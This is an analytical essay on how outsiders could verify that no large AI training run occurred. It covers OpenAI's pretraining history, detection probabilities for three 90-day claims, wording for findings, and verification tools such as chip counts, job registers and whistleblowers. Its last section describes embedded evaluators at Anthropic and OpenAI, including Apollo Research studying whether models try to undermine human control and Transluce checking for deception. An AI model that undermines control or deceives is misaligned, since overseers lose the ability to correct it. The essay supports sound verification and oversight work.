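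### The run that OpenAI had not completed

On November 28, 2025, Patel, Xie and Nishball wrote in *TPUv7*, a SemiAnalysis article about Google's chips, that since GPT-4o came out in May 2024, OpenAI's top researchers had not finished a "successful full-scale pre-training run" that led to a widely released frontier model. They mentioned this in passing, as a contrast with Google's success with Gemini 3, and gave no evidence for it there.

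People could easily have shortened this claim to "OpenAI has done no big pretraining run since GPT-4o", which was false because OpenAI had pretrained GPT-4.5, probably on tens of thousands of H100s, and released it in February 2025. The original claim is true only because of its qualifiers. *The Coding Assistant Breakdown* (Kan, Nanos and Kruse, 2026), which SemiAnalysis also published, called GPT-4.5 "failed" five months after the original claim, which explains the qualifier "successful".

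OpenAI was also working on new models when the claim appeared. Palazzolo reported in *Why OpenAI Should Worry About Google's Pretraining Prowess* that the company had recently struggled with pretraining, which fits what SemiAnalysis wrote. But Palazzolo then reported in *OpenAI Developing 'Garlic' Model to Counter Google's Recent Gains* that OpenAI's chief research officer had told colleagues about a new model, Garlic, that was doing well in internal tests. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Fast-Tracks New 'Garlic' AI Model*, Garlic included fixes from the pretraining of another model, Shallotpeat, which had been in development since at least October.

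OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5* reports that the company had not fully retrained a base model since GPT-4.5, which supports the view that there was a long gap. Kan and colleagues also call GPT-5.5 the company's first scale-up of pretraining since GPT-4.5, and add that Garlic "doesn't count". They dispute what OpenAI and Nvidia meant by announcing that the model had been "trained" on a cluster of 100,000 advanced chips, and say that only the later reinforcement learning took place there.

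The 2025 claim holds up fairly well as written. Much of it is about releases, which anyone can check, rather than training runs. For the rest, readers had to trust SemiAnalysis's sources. A claim that OpenAI had not even attempted such a run would have needed much better evidence.

Outsiders had good reasons to think a larger run was unlikely. Epoch AI argued in September 2025 that new reinforcement learning techniques let a developer reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. In its example, a developer could spend $20 million on pretraining instead of $200 million, with $2 million of later training in either case. OpenAI was also in a hurry because its rivals were catching up. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* adds that companies lacked enough computing power in one location to do a much bigger run efficiently.

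These arguments lower the prior probability of a run, but they are not evidence from a search for one. An analyst looking at OpenAI's spending would also have seen no dip, since Epoch AI estimates that the company's research computing budget grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

### Three claims about 90 days

Suppose a journalist asks about three claims, each covering the same 90 days, and the analyst answers a year after that period ends. In each case the analyst finds nothing and updates with the rule for an empty search. The detection probabilities below are illustrative guesses.

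**No run of 10^28 FLOP at a single US site.** This is the easiest of the three, because such a run would need a very large site. On B200s it would take 2,700 MW of IT power, or about 1,350 MW with 8-bit numbers, so the analyst should look for any site with at least 1,350 MW. The five largest AI data centers in the public census have about 3,900 MW in total, an average of less than 800 MW each.

The census figures could be too low. Epoch AI thinks 80 percent of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, which leaves perhaps one chance in ten that a site's power is more than 1.4 times the listed figure. The analyst should therefore look more closely at every site listed above about 960 MW, and a few of the largest may be near that. Construction dates can rule out a site, because the run would need the whole site for all 90 days. A site with half its buildings still under construction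 in the first month could not have hosted it.

A site this large would also have gas turbines or huge substations, thousands of construction workers, permits and local news coverage, so it is hard to imagine everyone overlooking it. Analysts are more likely to know about the site but underestimate its power. Allowing up to about 10 percent for that error and a few percent for an unknown site gives a detection probability of roughly 85 to 97 percent.

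The analyst converts all the sources' power figures into computation with the same assumption about chips, so an error in that assumption would affect every source. If an operator had chips twice as efficient as B200s, the threshold for a closer look would fall from 960 MW to 480 MW, and several more sites would meet it.

The finding could also go out of date quickly. OpenAI announced in its newsletter that it had joined a project in Pike County, Ohio, with a planned capacity of about 8 gigawatts. A single site of that size could do two 10^28 runs at once, even with 16-bit numbers. Once it was built, the analyst could no longer argue that no site was big enough and would have to work out what the site had computed. The finding is also only about single sites, so it wouldn't cover a run spread over several.

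**No run of 10^27 FLOP by a named company.** OpenAI, for example, clearly has the capacity for such a run, since outside estimates suggest that GPT-6 Astra took almost that much computation. An analyst therefore can't rule out the run by measuring the company's data centers, and the data centers would be busy whether or not the run took place.

The remaining evidence is mostly leaks and releases. Garlic and Shallotpeat show that the press does learn about unreleased models, sometimes within weeks. But neither report included a figure for computation, and OpenAI had not promised anyone that it wouldn't train them. Such a promise might have made its staff more careful, or it might have led more of them to object and talk. It isn't obvious which effect would be larger.

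Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that the model becomes public within a year, through a release or a leak, and a 50 percent chance that outsiders then correctly work out both its size and its dates. That gives a detection probability of 30 percent. Other reasonable guesses give a range of about 15 to 50 percent. Leaks, releases and staff profiles can also fail together, because all depend on what the company and its employees choose to make public.

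A denial from the company would add little. OpenAI wrote in the same newsletter that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and that its largest planned run of that kind "remains on hold" while smaller ones continued. There is no particular reason to doubt this, but a company breaking a promise would probably write something similar, and OpenAI gave no figure showing whether the smaller runs were below 10^27 FLOP. A new model, a former employee's account or a court document would change the analyst's estimate much more.

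A finding that no run of 10^26 FLOP took place anywhere in China would have to rule out every site that could have hosted one. Such a run needs 32,500 H100-equivalents, or half that with 8-bit numbers. The three working AI buildings at Huawei's Horinger campus alone hold an estimated 81,000, and many other sites could have hosted the run, including some that nobody outside China has located.

The best public evidence probably comes from Chinese models whose developers publish the weights. Pretraining takes roughly six operations per token (a fragment of text) for each active parameter, meaning each weight the model uses on that token. Kan and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters, so its developers would have had to train it on about 340 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 FLOP. The same formula gives about 14 trillion for the earlier DeepSeek-V3, which makes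 a 25-fold increase very hard to believe.

An analyst can therefore be confident that this model's pretraining stayed below the limit. But the calculation leaves out reinforcement learning and provides no evidence about unreleased models.

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of recognizing the run at its site and a 10 percent chance of learning about it from a leak or a release. If the two chances are independent, the detection probability is 19 percent, and a range of 5 to 25 percent seems fair. They may not be independent, because public records about Chinese companies are generally scarce, so all the sources are likely to have gaps in the same places.

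| Claim for 90 days | What a cautious analyst looks for | Illustrative detection probability | Chance of a run after an empty search, starting from 10% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No 10^28 FLOP run at a single US site | 650,000 B200s, 1,350 MW | 85–97% | 0.3–1.6% | 3–13% |
| No 10^27 FLOP run by OpenAI | 65,000 B200s, 135 MW | 15–50% | 5–9% | 33–46% |
| No 10^26 FLOP run in China | 6,500 B200s, 13 MW | 5–25% | 8–10% | 43–49% |

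Using the same priors throughout makes the rows easy to compare, but the priors are not equally plausible for each claim. A 10^28 run would be about ten times the size of GPT-6 Astra and would cost around $14 billion at ordinary rental prices, so a 10 percent prior is probably too high. For China, 10 percent makes sense only if an agreement forbids the run. Without an agreement, a 10^26 run is ordinary commercial work, and it is quite likely that somebody in the country did one.

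More work on the China claim would help only a little. Even if the analyst managed to double the chance of recognizing the run at its site, from 10 to 20 percent, the overall detection probability would rise only from 19 to 28 percent. If the chance of a run was 10 percent before the search, finding nothing would then lower it to 7.4 percent instead of 8.3 percent.

### A scale of wording

If the analyst publishes only the numbers, journalists and ministers will put them into words themselves, so it is better for the analyst to choose the wording first.

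| Wording | Evidence it demands |
|---|---|
| "No conclusion" | None. Use it when the search would probably have found nothing either way (detection probability below about 20%) |
| "No sign found" | A list of the sites, dates and sources searched, and an estimate of how often such a search would miss a run |
| "Unlikely above [size]" | A detection probability of at least about 80% at that size, including for a run somebody tried to hide, from sources that don't all fail together, plus the resulting probability |
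| "Excluded above [size]" | A demonstration that the chips or the power for such a run did not exist, with a wide margin for error, or a nearly complete account of what they were doing |

The cutoffs are a matter of judgment, and another analyst might reasonably set the third at 90 percent. It matters more that the last two phrases always include the size of the run, because "a frontier run is unlikely" is too vague without it.

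"Unlikely" also needs a number next to it. The directive that US intelligence analysts follow defines the word as a probability of 20 to 45 percent. An official used to that scale could infer a risk many times higher than the report's analyst meant.

"Excluded" should be a rare finding. It is justified for a run of 10^29 FLOP in China in those 90 days. Even with 8-bit numbers, such a run would have taken about 16 million H100-equivalents, and ChinaTalk's upper estimate for the country is 4.8 million. For the run to have happened, that estimate would have to be too low by a factor of more than three. The conclusion doesn't depend on anyone's motives, so a suspicious rival should accept it as readily as a neutral state.

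The claim about a single US site doesn't quite reach that level. The search supports wording such as "A run of more than 10^28 FLOP at one US site is unlikely. A reader who initially put the probability at 10 percent should now put it below 2 percent. We found no site with enough power, assuming chips about as efficient as Nvidia's B200." A rival who started at 80 percent could still put the probability at 11 percent with the most favorable detection probability in the range, and at 38 percent with the least favorable.

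For OpenAI, the right wording is "We found no sign of a run above 10^27 FLOP, but our search could easily have missed one." For China, it is "no conclusion", or at most "no sign found" if the detection probability is near the top of its range. The International Atomic Energy Agency is similarly cautious about states it has no real means of checking, and it would be odd for an analyst with far less access to claim more.

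A finding of "no conclusion" will disappoint people, but an analyst who reports one for China is more credible when ruling out a 10^28 FLOP training run in the United States.

### Two ways to get it wrong

A search that finds nothing is often reported as proof that no run took place. Suppose an analyst writes that a review of satellite images found no sign of a forbidden run in China. A newspaper shortens this to "Satellite study finds China kept AI pact", and a minister then cites the newspaper as confirmation. The analyst never claimed that, but the mistake is easy to make if the report puts the search's weaknesses in an appendix. The finding is much harder to misquote if the same sentence states those weaknesses, as in "Our search, which would miss at least three out of four such runs, found no sign of one."

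The opposite error is to treat missing records as proof of guilt, as many analysts did with Iraq. Suppose a company can't produce its computing logs for March. If 70 percent of violators would lack those logs, but so would 50 percent of compliant companies, the missing logs multiply the odds of a violation by only 1.4, which raises a 10 percent probability to about 13 percent.

The same gap in the logs would be much stronger evidence against the company if it had agreed in advance to keep them. Perhaps only 5 percent of compliant companies would then lack them, so their absence would multiply the odds by 14 and raise a 10 percent suspicion to about 61 percent. A duty to keep records therefore makes it easier for an honest company to clear itself and gives outsiders some reason to worry when the records are missing.

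### What access would add

Access would help with all three claims, but some need far more of it than others. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes physical inspections in which inspectors count the chips at declared data centers. These inspections could start as soon as governments agreed to them.

A chip count might be enough for the claim about a single US site, because only a few sites are anywhere near the required size. If inspectors counted far fewer than 650,000 B200s at each of those, the analyst could change the finding from "unlikely" to "excluded". The inspectors wouldn't need to see any code or learn what the chips were computing.

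Counting chips doesn't help with the claim about OpenAI, because the company is already known to have enough for a frontier training run. It would have to declare what it used them for. *Mechanisms to Verify* describes how this could work. The owner keeps a register of every job its chips run. The verifier checks the register, for example by rerunning parts of some jobs in a data center that both sides trust, and then calculates whether enough chip time is unaccounted for to allow a violation.

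If OpenAI had 2 million H100-equivalents, they would provide about 4.3 billion chip-hours in 90 days. A run of 10^27 FLOP takes about 700 million chip-hours, or 350 million with 8-bit numbers. To rule out even the 8-bit run, a verifier would have to account for about 92 percent of the available chip-hours. An accountant with the full register could attempt this demanding task, but an analyst with satellite images could not.

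The chip-based and device-based layers that Baker and colleagues describe would make the register harder to falsify. Chips that log their own activity might eventually give the smallest margin of error of any method, and some of the separate devices would work with existing chips. Until these layers are ready, the verifier would have to rely mostly on documents, visits and interviews.

Establishing the China claim would require access to a whole country. If the two governments tracked chips as well as the AI Futures Project hopes, they would locate 98.5 percent of them. That would leave 42,000 of the 2.8 million H100-equivalents unlocated, which is still more than the 32,500 the run requires. The governments would also have to know what all the located chips were doing.

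One proposal would make the second task easier by having inspectors limit the connections between groups of chips. In the example from *Mechanisms to Verify*, 128 chips have fast links to one another, but their link to the outside is only fast enough to send answers to customers and too slow to exchange the data that a large training run needs. Inspectors could check this by looking at the hardware, without reading any code. The limit would apply only to chips they know about, and China would have to accept foreign inspectors in a very large number of buildings.

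Insider reports are probably the quickest way to improve the odds of detecting a run. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs relatively simple and ready to use, but caution that their effectiveness is unclear and depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. If, for example, 200 people know about a run and each independently has a 0.5 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 63 percent. With 50 people, it is 22 percent.

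Combining the 63 percent with a search that had a 15 percent chance of finding the run raises the detection probability to about 69 percent. If neither turns up anything, an initial 10 percent suspicion falls to 3.4 percent. That would put the finding for China well within "no sign found", which satellite images alone could hardly do. But people in the same organization influence one another, so the true detection probability might be much lower. It also depends on whether they trust the program to protect them.

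### The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that an outside team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, had started work with access much like an employee's. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. METR will publish its results. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic cannot veto the results but can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings.

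That is an improvement on earlier terms. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published text.

OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers four outside organizations with narrower tasks:

- Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine human control, and whether OpenAI would notice.
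- METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, using saved versions of the model, its practice answers and the monitoring records.
- Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing the company's own alignment tests, which check for behavior such as deception.
- Goodfire will analyze what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

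Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's account of the terms for publishing its findings. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

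Readers should not treat a disclosed refusal to confirm as an admission, because that would repeat the mistake about missing records. The refusal might hide something serious, or it might protect a trade secret. But Apollo's right to list the questions it couldn't assess is very useful, because readers need that list to tell "no sign found" from "no conclusion".

Critics think the access is too limited. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organizations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet,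 that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz welcomes the program but thinks it falls well short of the employee-level access that Altman promised in September.

SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it has too few staff, close social ties to the company (some of which METR discloses), and no authority that Anthropic couldn't withdraw. But NPR reports that a recent assessment of how much Anthropic uses AI to speed up its own model development has alarmed people in the field, so evaluators can evidently publish findings that are awkward for a company.

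Independence matters even more for a negative claim. If METR reported that it found nothing, readers would have to trust that it had looked everywhere and felt free to object. People would believe a report that Anthropic had broken a limit, because METR would have little to gain from accusing its host.

No evaluator at OpenAI has been assigned to establish that a run did not take place. METR will study one very large run, but studying one run can't show that there was no other. To support the claim about OpenAI, an evaluator would need a list of the company's computing clusters (including rented ones), the register of jobs for the 90 days, and permission to publish a sentence about the largest total. This information is modest compared with what Apollo's team will see, and OpenAI could add it to the next round of assessments.

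Anthropic may be closer to this already. It lists computing and training information as too commercially sensitive to publish, and gives this as a reason to let evaluators see internal information and share their conclusions. METR could then, in principle, state that no run above 10^27 FLOP took place, without revealing how many chips Anthropic has. Outsiders couldn't check the evidence, but they would get an answer.

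Establishing the claim about China would require similar teams at every company and ministry in the country with access to about 16,000 H100-equivalents. Someone would first have to identify those organizations.
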